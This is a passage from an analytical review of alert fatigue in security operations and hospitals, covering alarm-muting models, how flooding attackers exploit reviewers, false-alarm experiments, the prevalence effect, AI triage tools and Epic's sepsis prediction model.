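A simplified version shows how much this can matter. Suppose a correct decision earns 1, an unknown alarm costs c, and the reviewer never makes a wrong decision. If q is the chance of a correct decision on a highlighted alarm, the average cost per inspection is

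mc − q(1 + c).

With βτ = 2 and c = 1, this cost is lowest when the software highlights every alarm. With c = 0.2, it is lowest at every fourth alarm, so the formula reproduces both of Huang and Zhu's patterns. But a reviewer faces the same stream of alarms whatever the software highlights, so cost per alarm is a fairer comparison. Dividing by m gives

c − (1 + c)q/m,

which is lowest where q/m is highest. That is at every third alarm, whatever c is. In this simplified case, muting helps even when unresolved alarms are very expensive, because an interrupted inspection leaves an alarm just as unresolved as a muted one.

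### Stress, experience and learned muting

In a second paper, *RADAMS* (2021), Huang and Zhu made the muting more flexible and the simulated reviewer more realistic. The model includes the reviewer's stress, expertise and efficiency. It draws on the Yerkes–Dodson law, the principle in psychology that people perform best under moderate stress.

The journal version, Huang and Zhu (2022), applies the model to an industrial plant. Attackers target either the controllers that run its machinery or its data centres. Each alarm shows which of these is under attack and whether its criticality is high or low. Real attacks are more likely to be labelled high, but the label isn't always right.

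One simulation varied the number of distractions the reviewer could tolerate. Up to that number, the reviewer worked at full efficiency, and beyond it efficiency gradually declined. Muting helped less when the reviewer could tolerate more distractions, with its benefit falling from about $200 at zero to about $50 at two. The simulated reviewer never gained from mild stress in this test, although the Yerkes–Dodson law predicts such a gain.

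The software learns how many alarms to mute after each inspected one, from none to three, instead of using a fixed number. It keeps a loss estimate for each combination of alarm category and number of muted alarms. After every inspection, it moves the relevant estimate a little towards the sum of the loss just observed and the estimated future loss. At first, it tries all four options at random, and over many inspections the estimates settle.

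| Category of the inspected alarm | Risk without muting | Risk with learned muting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery, low criticality | $1,377 | $1,153 | 16% |
| Machinery, high criticality | $1,527 | $1,221 | 20% |
| Data centre, low criticality | $1,378 | $1,154 | 16% |
| Data centre, high criticality | $1,620 | $1,358 | 16% |

The software learned to mute the next three alarms, the maximum allowed, for all four categories. Under the standard settings, its strategy was therefore the same as highlighting every fourth alarm. The savings show the value of muting, but not of adapting it to the category.

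As Huang and Zhu raised the penalty for an incomplete response, the best number of alarms to mute after a low-criticality alarm fell step by step from three to zero, but the best number after a high-criticality alarm remained three.

### What the flood costs the attacker

In Huang and Zhu's simulations, a faster flood raised the risk with or without muting, though muting slowed the increase over a wide range of rates. They also describe an "attacker's dilemma", in which the most harmful floods require the most resources, so an attacker with limited resources can't carry them out.

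In the paper's budget formula, the attacker's cost is the number of alarms multiplied by the average cost of producing one. Twice as many alarms therefore cost twice as much, so the cost does not grow exponentially with the frequency of the attack, as the paper claims. In the simulation, a real attack costs $0.04 and a cheap decoy costs a tenth of that. With the assumed budget of $270 a day, an attacker who sends only real attacks can afford 6,750 of them. If 80% of the alarms are cheap decoys, the same budget pays for about 24,100 alarms, or one every 3.6 seconds.

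Doubling that flood would cost another $270 a day. This might stop a vandal, but probably not a criminal group that expects to extort a large sum from a company. An attacker with a fixed budget does face the dilemma, but how strongly it deters them depends on prices that Huang and Zhu assumed.

The most harmful mix of real and decoy attacks also depends on the resources each requires. When decoys required few resources, the risk rose steadily as the attacker used a larger share of them, and above 80% the learned muting no longer reduced the risk. When a decoy required half the resources of a real attack, the most harmful mix was about half of each. Muting therefore failed in the case most like a classic flood, with a few real attacks among a great many decoys that require few resources.

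### Hiding among the muted alarms

Attackers can also exploit a fixed muting rule. If the software highlights every third alarm, it mutes two thirds of the real attacks that arrive at random. An attacker who can work out the count does better by sending the real attack immediately after a decoy is highlighted. Counting is easier during a flood, because most of the alarms are the attacker's own. This resembles the target conditioning that Patton and colleagues described, except that the attacker doesn't have to teach anyone to ignore the alarm.

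Huang and Zhu charge for each muted alarm, but the charge is the same whether the alarm was a decoy or a real attack. In the second paper, it is $300. For an attack on a data centre, the reward is $100 when the reviewer identifies a real attack and $80 when the reviewer dismisses a decoy. If an attacker swapped a real attack in a highlighted place with a decoy in a muted one, the score would fall by only $20, even though the reviewer would no longer see the attack.

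Even with muting by category, the software can mute a critical alarm because of when it arrives, since the number of muted alarms depends on the alarm under inspection and not on the alarms that follow. When unresolved alarms carry a high penalty, a decoy that looks critical still makes the software mute the next three alarms, while one that looks harmless may not make it mute any. In the simulations, the attacker can change the rate and mix of alarms but doesn't time attacks in response to the muting.

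Other researchers had already allowed for attackers who adapt. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) treats the choice of which database alarms to audit as a game, because rule-breakers change their behaviour when the auditing changes. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) similarly argued that any fixed order of inspection lets attackers choose attacks that the defender rarely investigates. In their model, the defender chooses alarms partly at random, so even an attacker who knows the policy and all past inspections can't know which alarms the defender will investigate next.

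To find such a policy, Tong and colleagues start with a few strategies for each side and work out the best way to mix them. They then train each side to find the strategy that does best against the other side's mix, add it to that side's strategies, and repeat both steps. In simulated intrusion and fraud cases, the resulting policy was significantly more effective than the alternatives they compared it with. It did better in nearly all cases even when some assumptions about the attacker were wrong.

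The software in Huang and Zhu's model could also highlight alarms at random instead of by a fixed count. If it highlights each alarm independently with probability one half, which is the best probability at βτ = 2, the yield is 0.184, compared with 0.226 for highlighting every third alarm. The reviewer makes about a fifth fewer correct decisions, but the attacker can no longer count alarms to find a position that won't be highlighted. The table compares this random rule with other simple rules, using the best setting for each.

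| Rule | Yield at 12 alarms an hour | Yield at 24 alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight every alarm | 0.135 | 0.018 |
| Highlight at random | 0.184 | 0.092 |
| Highlight at fixed intervals | 0.226 | 0.131 |
| Mute everything until the inspection is finished | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Let alarms wait and pick the next one at random | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Muting everything until the reviewer has finished avoids all interruptions, but it is the easiest rule to exploit, because the attacker only has to send a decoy and then the real attack while the reviewer is busy. The lottery doesn't have this weakness, though an attacker could still send a burst of decoys after a real attack to interrupt its inspection. Letting alarms wait solves both problems and keeps the reviewer constantly busy, but it helps only if the alarms are still worth inspecting later. Much of the value of muting in Huang and Zhu's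 model therefore depends on their assumption that alarms can't wait.

An adaptive attacker can also find flaws that ordinary simulations miss. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) showed this in a test of software that the US Army Research Laboratory had helped develop. The software decides when to call in extra analysts to keep a queue of alarms short. The regular staff could inspect 1,920 alarms an hour, one more than the normal load. The software also had a reserve of 28,800 extra inspections for each two-week period.

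Shah and colleagues trained a simulated attacker to add alarms at the worst moments. The attack failed as long as the attacker had no more extra alarms than the defender had extra inspections. But they noticed that each analyst called in stayed for at least 15 minutes, enough for 60 inspections, and that the simulated attacker could also send alarms only in batches of 60. Without that restriction, the attacker could use a small number of alarms to exhaust the reserve of extra inspections and then overwhelm the queue. In the extreme case, if every extra alarm made the software call in an analyst, 480 alarms would use up all 28,800 extra inspections.

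After Shah and colleagues retrained the software against this attack, they found no other harmful attack. Huang and Zhu's muting rules would need a similar test before anyone relied on them during an attack. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 core studies and report that such tests are rare. They warn that systems that learn to suppress alarms need safeguards against attacker-controlled blind spots.

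### The assumed human reviewer

The model's formula is exact, but its usefulness depends on the values used to describe people. Huang and Zhu assumed average inspection times of 6 to 8 seconds for decoys and 15 to 20 seconds for real attacks, with some random variation. The average time between alarms was 6 to 15 seconds. They based the inspection times on work by Shah and colleagues, and the rewards and costs on analysts' salaries and estimated losses.

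These times are plausible for a quick first look. At the centre that Shah and colleagues describe, an analyst checks 60 alarms in 15 minutes, or one every 15 seconds, to judge how severe each is and whether it needs a detailed inspection. Deciding whether a serious alarm is a real attack takes much longer. In the *SherAgent* (2026) user study, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alarm.

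If an alarm arrived every ten seconds and an investigation took ten minutes, βτ would be 60. The reviewer would then have almost no chance of finishing if the software muted three alarms after each highlighted one. It would have to mute about 60 in a row to give the reviewer an even chance. The simulated saving of up to 20% therefore can't be applied to detailed investigations.

The first paper's case study also gives the simulated reviewer an unusually sharp threshold, with no chance of a correct decision until the time τ has passed and the maximum chance after that. A real analyst who is interrupted after nine of ten minutes may already have a good idea of the answer and can often return to the case. Huang and Zhu's general model allows accuracy to rise in several steps, which would be more realistic, but someone would have to measure the size of each step. Muting would probably help less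 if interrupted inspections were still partly useful.

All alarms in the model come from the attacker, and in the first case study 40% of them are real attacks. A real security team also gets many false alarms from harmless activity. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large organisation in which about 0.01% of daily alarms were linked to real attacks. At that rate, a reviewer would inspect 10,000 alarms on average for each real one, and might learn to ignore them all, as Axelsson feared. In Huang and Zhu's first case study, the reviewer recognises 90% of real attacks whenever there is enough time, however many decoys came before. Experiments with people are needed to test whether reviewers stay that accurate when nearly all alarms are false.

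## An experiment on false alarms in computer security

Lucas Layman and William Roden, of the University of North Carolina Wilmington, tested how people cope when most alarms are false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* reports that people who saw a larger share of false alarms took longer, and that a much smaller share of the alarms they passed on were real. Most of that drop in precision occurred because a smaller share of the alarms they saw were real to begin with, and some of the extra time may be due to differences between the people in each group.

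### Fifty impossible journeys

Participants played junior analysts who had to escalate each alarm to a senior colleague or dismiss it. All the alarms concerned "impossible travel", which intrusion detectors report when someone logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins. One real alarm showed logins from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart, both through ordinary internet providers. Another alarm showed logins from Miami and London 54 minutes apart, but it was false because the Miami login came through a mobile network, and a traveller's phone may keep connecting through its home country.

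Roden had worked as a security analyst at the university and modelled the alarms on real ones from its systems. Participants could consult a "Security Playbook" with typical travel times and a level of concern for each city. They had no time limit, and nobody told them how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right. Two extra alarms included instructions on which answer to choose, to catch anyone who clicked without reading. One person failed this check, which left 51 participants, most of them students.

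Each person judged 50 alarms, of which 25 (50%) were false in one group and 43 (86%) in the other.

| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Median sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mean sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Mean share of alarms judged correctly | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
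| Mean time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not (p = 0.098). Afterwards, participants rated their mental effort, frustration and other aspects of workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of its scales, and they were equally confident in their decisions.

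### Why precision fell

Precision depends on the mix of alarms as well as on the reviewer. If p is the prevalence of real alarms, s the reviewer's sensitivity and f the share of false alarms the reviewer wrongly escalates, then

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

With a mean sensitivity of 0.78, people in the 50% group escalated about 19.5 of their 25 real alarms. Their precision was 0.80, so they also escalated about 4.9 of the 25 false ones, or a fifth. If they had judged 7 real and 43 false alarms in the same way, they would have escalated about 5.5 real and 8.4 false ones, and their precision would have fallen by about half, to 0.39, only because more of the alarms were false.

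The paper doesn't report f, but the figures for overall correctness suggest a higher value. If people in the 50% group judged 37.5 of 50 alarms correctly, and 19.5 of those were real, they wrongly escalated 7 of the 25 false alarms, or 28%. This would lower the expected precision in the other group to 0.31. Layman and Roden measured a median precision of 0.33 and a mean of 0.42 in that group, which is close to both estimates.

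They suggest psychological reasons for the fall. People who saw many real alarms may have become better at recognizing them, while those who saw few may have escalated doubtful cases to be safe. One participant in the 86% group described doing this. But the same calculation from overall correctness suggests that this group wrongly escalated only about 23% of its false alarms, slightly less than the other group. Even if its members were cautious, they don't seem to have been unusually quick to escalate.

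Because of the low precision, the senior analyst would still have to review about 15 cases from each person in the 86% group, only 5 of them real. The junior analysts would have raised the share of real alarms from 14% to a third, but they would also have dismissed two of the seven real ones. If only 1 alarm in 100 were real and they judged alarms as accurately as before, about 3% of the cases they escalated would be real. Axelsson's argument about rare attacks therefore applies to people screening alarms as well as to detectors.

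### Who took longer, and over what

The clearest effect on people seems to be on time, but the groups differed in more than their alarms. Roden's master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), which gave the first account of the experiment, reports that a mistake put all 20 students from one class in the 50% group. Of the other 32 participants, 27 went into the other group. These 27 included most of the 11 volunteers who weren't from either of the two classes used in the experiment. The volunteers took 23.6 minutes on average, compared with 16.7 for all participants.

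Even if all 11 volunteers had been in the 86% group, its other members would have averaged about 16 minutes, two minutes more than the 50% group. The volunteers therefore can't easily explain the whole difference. But most of the 50% group came from a single information security course, so the remaining two minutes may partly reflect differences between the classes.

False alarms may also take longer to judge. An analyst can quickly recognise a real alarm when the screen shows Moscow, but has to rule out several possibilities before dismissing a false alarm. If everyone in both groups had spent 8 seconds on each real alarm and 24 on each false one, the averages would have been 16 and 22 seconds, close to those in the experiment. Layman and Roden note that someone still needs to compare the times for the two kinds of alarm.

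Whatever the cause, the extra seconds would matter in a queue. At 15.6 seconds per alarm, a reviewer can judge 231 an hour, and at 21.4 seconds only 168. If 150 alarms arrive per hour, the queue formula gives an average time from arrival to decision of 44 seconds for the faster reviewer and more than three minutes for the slower one. At 200 an hour, the slower reviewer keeps falling behind. The experiment could not show this, because the two groups differed in how many alarms were false but had the same total number of alarms and as much time as they wanted.

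### Five alarms with a new label

In the thesis, the second group sees 2 real and 48 false alarms, a false-alarm share of 96%. The later paper describes the same experiment with 7 real and 43 false alarms. The project's data page, *Cry Wolf simulated events*, offers two versions of the dataset that differ in the time between logins for five alarms. Perhaps the travel times participants saw for these five alarms were too short to be innocent, and the researchers later counted the alarms as real.

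Other details support this. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), a companion paper on the materials, lists 30 real and 43 false alarms in total, but the categories it describes add up to 25 and 48. The relabelling probably affected the 50% group too. That group's lowest and median sensitivities, 0.31 and 0.83, match 9 and 24 out of 29 real alarms, but no whole number out of 25. With 29 real and 21 false alarms, the group's false-alarm share would be 42%. The two estimates of the share of false alarms it wrongly escalated would then almost agree, at 27% and 29%, and the expected precision for the other group would be about 0.3. This strengthens the arithmetic explanation.

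The new labels matter most for sensitivity. By the thesis's count, the group with more false alarms had only two real alarms, one of them deliberately obvious, and caught 98% of them, compared with 84% in the other group. Roden concluded that people surrounded by harmless activity become good at noticing anything unusual. Under the new labels, the same group had seven real alarms and its average sensitivity was 69%, which means that its members caught only about 57% of the five relabelled alarms. Because the result changes direction when five alarms are relabelled, it can't show whether false alarms make people miss attacks. A better test would give both groups the same real alarms and vary only the number of false ones.

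The alarms also varied a great deal in difficulty. Roden and Layman report that everyone classified certain alarms correctly, while only 16% of the 86% group classified the hardest one correctly. Several of the hard ones were false alarms about mobile phones, which the playbook explained in a single line near the end. One group had so few real alarms that a difference in difficulty could easily hide an effect of false alarms or be mistaken for one.

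### Missing what is rare

An experiment with email supports the fear that reviewers miss rare threats. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) simulated an office job and gave each participant 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1% than at the higher rates. According to Roden's thesis, the experiment had 30 participants in three groups, and each session lasted about an hour. Each participant in the 1% group received only three attacks, so that group's result rests on roughly 30 attacks.

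This is an example of the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Sawyer and Hancock found that accuracy fell with the logarithm of prevalence, so each halving of prevalence lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. If reviewers caught 90% of attacks when 20% of messages were attacks, and five points fewer each time that share halved, they would catch 80% at a prevalence of 5% and about 68% at 1%.

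One consequence is that as automation removes more attacks, the person becomes more likely to miss those that remain. Sawyer and Hancock call this the "prevalence paradox". In the invented example, reviewers who receive 500 attacks among 10,000 messages miss 100 of them. If a new filter removes 400 of the attacks, prevalence falls to about 1%, and the reviewers miss 32 of the remaining 100. The filter is still worth having, but the reviewers would have missed only 20 if they had stayed as accurate.

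An attacker can lower prevalence too, by adding harmless cases. If a queue contains 5 threats among 100 cases, adding 400 harmless ones reduces the prevalence from 5% to 1%. By the same invented rule, a reviewer with plenty of time for all 500 cases would catch 68% of the threats instead of 80%. A flood might therefore do harm even when the organisation has hired enough people to handle it. Sawyer and Hancock discuss the possibility of deliberately inflicting this condition on an opponent, but in their experiment they set the share of attacks and did not test a flood.

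Research on airport security offers an explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people search X-ray images of bags for forbidden objects. When about 2% of images contain a target, rather than 50%, people are less willing to report one. They catch fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. They also decide sooner that nothing is there and look directly at fewer objects in each image.

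Signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to report one of them, shows why this can be reasonable. To keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible, a reviewer should report a threat when

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false report / cost of a missed threat),

where L is how many times more likely the evidence is if the case is a threat than if it is harmless. If both errors cost the same, the evidence at a prevalence of 50% only has to favour a threat slightly. At 2%, it has to be 49 times more likely under a threat. Such caution makes sense for someone sorting holiday photographs. In security, a missed attack may cost thousands of times as much as an unnecessary report, so a reviewer who becomes this cautious because most cases are harmless will miss threats that an organisation would gladly pay to catch.

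In Layman and Roden's experiment, the 86% group had a lower mean sensitivity and seems to have escalated a smaller share of its false alarms, as would be expected if people applied a more cautious standard. But the differences are small, and seven real alarms per person are too few to confirm them. Layman and Roden suggest that sensitivity may fall noticeably only when real alarms are very rare, since the effect appeared in the email study when 99% of messages were harmless. People also took longer in both computer tasks when threats were rarer, whereas the baggage studies found faster "no target" decisions. Reading login details or messages differs from searching a picture, so the explanation from X-ray images may be incomplete for these tasks.

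According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the prevalence effect, and most attempts to reduce it have had little success. Experience and good intentions alone are therefore unlikely to remove it.

### More alerts in the same fifty minutes

An experiment on flooding attacks should vary the number of alarms and limit the time. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) came closer to this. In it, 124 master's students worked, mostly in pairs, as analysts in a real university security operations centre (SOC), the kind of team that monitors an organisation's network. All 63 groups had 50 minutes to find two simulated attacks in recorded network traffic. For 32 groups, the detection software used its default rules. For the other 31, the researchers switched off 14% of the rules. The disabled rules reported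 things like chat programs and did not concern either attack.

One attack, modelled on the Mirai botnet, set off several high-priority alerts, while the other, which exploited a mail server, set off only one. With fewer irrelevant alerts, 17 of 31 groups (55%) reported the mail server attack, compared with 9 of 32 (28%) with the default rules. About as many groups reported the more conspicuous Mirai-style attack in each condition (12 and 10, respectively). Seven groups found both attacks with fewer irrelevant alerts, compared with one with the default rules.

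Rosso and colleagues describe the groups with fewer alerts as about three times more likely to report the mail server attack. That figure is an odds ratio, and their probability of reporting it was about twice as high. The groups that found an attack described its stages about equally well under either set of rules. Rosso and colleagues suggest that the extra alerts overwhelmed the other groups or took so much of their time that they never reached the second attack.

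This is better evidence for saturated attention than Layman and Roden's experiment, because the time was fixed. When people have as long as they like, extra work slows them down, but with a deadline it can make them miss an attack. Detection suffered for the attack that had a single alert, and an intruder hiding in a flood would presumably try to cause as few genuine alerts as possible.

However, the experiment can't separate the effect of volume from that of prevalence, because removing irrelevant alerts both reduced the number the students had to read and raised the share that mattered. The paper reports how many rules the researchers switched off, but not how many alerts this removed. Students also knew there was at least one attack to find and earned extra credit for finding one, while a real analyst may work a whole shift without an attack.

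In *Cyber Vigilance* (2014), Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues varied the rate of events and the share of real signals in a simulated cyber defence task. They advise designers to keep the workload within what operators can process. In a separate article with the same main title, Sawyer and colleagues conclude that defenders may be vulnerable to deception that targets the human rather than the machine. None of the experiments described here combined a deliberate flood, a fixed deadline and professional analysts.

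### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Security professionals describe conditions similar to those in these experiments. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. One lead analyst estimated that 99% of alarms were false but added that "we still have to look at them".

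The proportion of investigated alerts that were real threats varied widely between workplaces. One participant found 1 real threat in every 100 alerts, while another found 50 in 200. With a prevalence of 1% in one centre and 25% in the other, the prevalence effect might be serious in the first and slight in the second.

Some participants worked where tools produced more than 100,000 alerts a day for fewer than 20 analysts, or over 5,000 per analyst. At the 21 seconds per alarm in Layman and Roden's experiment, an analyst would need about 29 hours to judge 5,000. In practice, software combines many alerts into fewer alarms before anyone looks at them, so the way it combines them determines what people never see.

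The interviewers learned that analysts used the term "false positive" for two different things. A false alarm in the strict sense has no security-related event behind it. A "benign trigger" occurs when the detector correctly finds what it was looking for, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a detector may report an old, vulnerable version of Java that a company knows about but still needs. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed 99% were benign triggers.

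Many of the harmless alarms in the Wilmington experiment were of this kind too. The detector correctly found logins from two distant cities within a short time, but one of them came through a mobile network, a cloud server or a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be somewhere else. A more accurate detector of impossible travel would still raise these alarms, so the reviewer needs information about the user to judge them.

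The distinction may explain a disagreement among researchers. In an earlier interview study, Kokulu and colleagues found that staff did not consider false positives a major problem. Analysts may say that a tool works correctly and still spend most of the day dismissing its alarms. A count of the tool's mistakes would then greatly underestimate their workload.

Better rules can remove some false alarms, but analysts need to know the organisation to recognise benign triggers. One team spent time investigating a surge of unusual network traffic caused by a new security tool. Someone had installed it without telling them, and even the networking team at the next desks didn't know about it. In another case, a shop sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Those words are also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts could not switch the rule off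 because it might detect a real attack.

Analysts who monitor other companies' networks have a further reason to pass on doubtful cases. Interviewees said that these analysts were afraid of failing to report something to a customer, and that the team might face fines. A participant in the 86% group also escalated extra alarms to be safe, but here the next reviewer has to deal with them and may learn to distrust them. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the theft of card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. Target's staff in Bangalore escalated an alarm about the malicious software, but the team in Minneapolis took no action, perhaps because it was sceptical of such alarms.

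The study describes how analysts understand their work but doesn't measure how often they miss attacks. Most interviewees worked for security companies, and the researchers reached them through senior managers, so the sample may not represent the profession.

### Fewer alerts, longer explanations

Analysts in the Oxford study wanted alarms that came with reasons and context. More recent AI tools provide both, but reading this material also takes effort. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes 32 interviews that the doctoral researcher Raghvendra Singh conducted with security professionals in finance, health care, technology and other industries. They reported that AI tools had reduced the number of alerts, but that the remaining cases came with long explanations, confidence scores and trails of evidence, which analysts had to assess.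 Singh calls this "explanation load".

Whether such a tool saves time depends on how long each case takes to review. Suppose an analyst used to spend just under three hours a day checking 500 alerts at 20 seconds each. If AI reduces them to 30 cases but each needs six minutes, the work still takes three hours. An attacker could then saturate the analyst's attention with far fewer cases than before, provided the AI tool let them through.

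Singh's interviewees also had to consider whether they could later defend a decision to regulators, lawyers or auditors. When a person disagreed with the AI, some organisations required a second opinion, two approvals or a written justification. A second reviewer may catch an error, but each disputed case then takes two people's time. Trust in the tools rose after visible successes and fell after mistakes, so the same recommendation might get a careful check one month and a quick approval the next.

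These are people's accounts of their work, and the university's article, which AI wrote and a member of staff edited, gives no measurements of time or accuracy. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*, an industry study of a vendor's AI tool, reports a more favourable result. Among analysts without the tool, the completeness of investigations fell by 29% and the length of their notes by 27%. Both held up much better among those who used it. The two accounts are compatible if the tool did some of the investigation itself, since an analyst who doesn't have to gather the evidence may save time even after reading a long explanation of it.

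## Hospital warnings and AI-supported mammography

Much of the evidence so far comes from students, online volunteers and simulations. Hospitals can provide evidence closer to real work because their software records how practising doctors respond to thousands of alerts. Reminders and warnings have added to clinicians' load, and clinicians ignore most of them. In Swedish breast screening, however, an AI system cut the number of image readings by radiologists by 44%, and they found more cancers.

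### Reminders in patients' records

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians' software displayed reminders about overdue care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, usually when they opened a patient's record. It also displayed alerts about drug interactions and allergies when they wrote a prescription. The median clinician received 4,227 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

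Ancker and colleagues wanted to distinguish between two explanations for alert fatigue, overload and desensitisation. If clinicians are overloaded, those who receive more alerts should accept a smaller share of them. If clinicians become desensitised to an alert as they get used to it, they should respond to a new alert best in the first months and less well after that.

The comparison between clinicians supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, on average. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. The likelihood of acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

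To see what the 30% means, suppose one clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A colleague who gets four would be expected to accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit, so the fourth reminder leads to no additional care. It may have distracted the colleague from the other three, but it may also have been a reminder that nobody needed to act on, in which case the acceptance rate falls even though the colleague is just as attentive.

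The same doubt applies to studies of hospitals that removed alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. If the hospital had removed half of its alerts, and pharmacists had always overridden those, the rate would have fallen from 93% to 86% even if they treated the remaining alerts as before.

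The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to acceptance. This is only weak evidence against overload, because yearly totals mostly reflect how much someone worked at that organisation. A doctor who sees patients two days a week can be just as rushed on those days as a full-time colleague. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on volume. Ancker and colleagues suspect that differences between the clinicians' patients account for this.

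To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before declining, and the rest showed no clear pattern. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians already saw dozens of others. If they had already become used to reminders in general, their response to each new one would have started low and had little room to fall. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

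Nobody checked which of the more than a million reminders needed a response. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed 88% of its repeats for the same patient. This may reflect fatigue, but it could also be reasonable if the patient had refused the vaccine. The study gives good evidence that more reminders are associated with lower acceptance, but much weaker evidence that patients were harmed.

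### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Patients need treatment quickly, so a missed warning can be fatal. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the risk is high.

Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital and published the results in 2021. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays (7%). At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find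 one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If staff picked patients at random, they would have to evaluate about 15 to find one case.

Doctors would already have known about many of those cases. Only 183 of the patients whom the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 patients it flagged. An alert could have made the most difference for these 183.

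Epic, the model's developer, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Singh attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way partly learns to recognise patients whom doctors are already treating.

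Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's objection that the Michigan team had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms. A low threshold has this effect in any such model, but a higher one would have missed even more cases than the 67% the model already missed.

### The second version

These figures no longer apply to many hospitals, because Epic released a new version in 2022. According to the company, 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four American health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site, with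 an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92.

To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis. Precision was almost the same in the earlier test, but the old model caught only 33% of cases. The two tests are only roughly comparable because they defined sepsis differently and the second included patients who visited only the emergency department.

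The number of alerts per sepsis case depends on the time window used. Over a whole hospital stay, there were 4 to 8 alerts for each case. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis begins within the next 12 hours, the figure rises to between 21 and 35. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient whose score stays above the threshold for two hours can trigger eight alerts unless the hospital silences the repeats.

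Silencing alerts can also worsen a model's performance. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston where the new version ran without showing its scores to staff. There were six false alerts for every true one when counted by patient, with an AUC of 0.86, and 24 when counted hour by hour, with an AUC of 0.62. Muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first lowered the AUC further, to 0.53, which is barely better than guessing.

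They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alerts early in their stay, and that these early alerts then mute the ones that come when sepsis is close. Huang and Zhu's model of muted alarms has the same weakness. In a hospital, however, the first alert may still help, because a nurse who checked the patient at noon might keep a closer watch all afternoon. The calculation doesn't allow for this.

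### How staff respond to warnings

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, published in October 2026, cites a large hospital system where alerts interrupted staff 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of their time. That averages just under five seconds per alert, too little to examine anything. The lost working time is small for a large hospital system, and the interruptions and the habit of clicking alerts away probably do more harm. The same paper mentions research in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of alerts.

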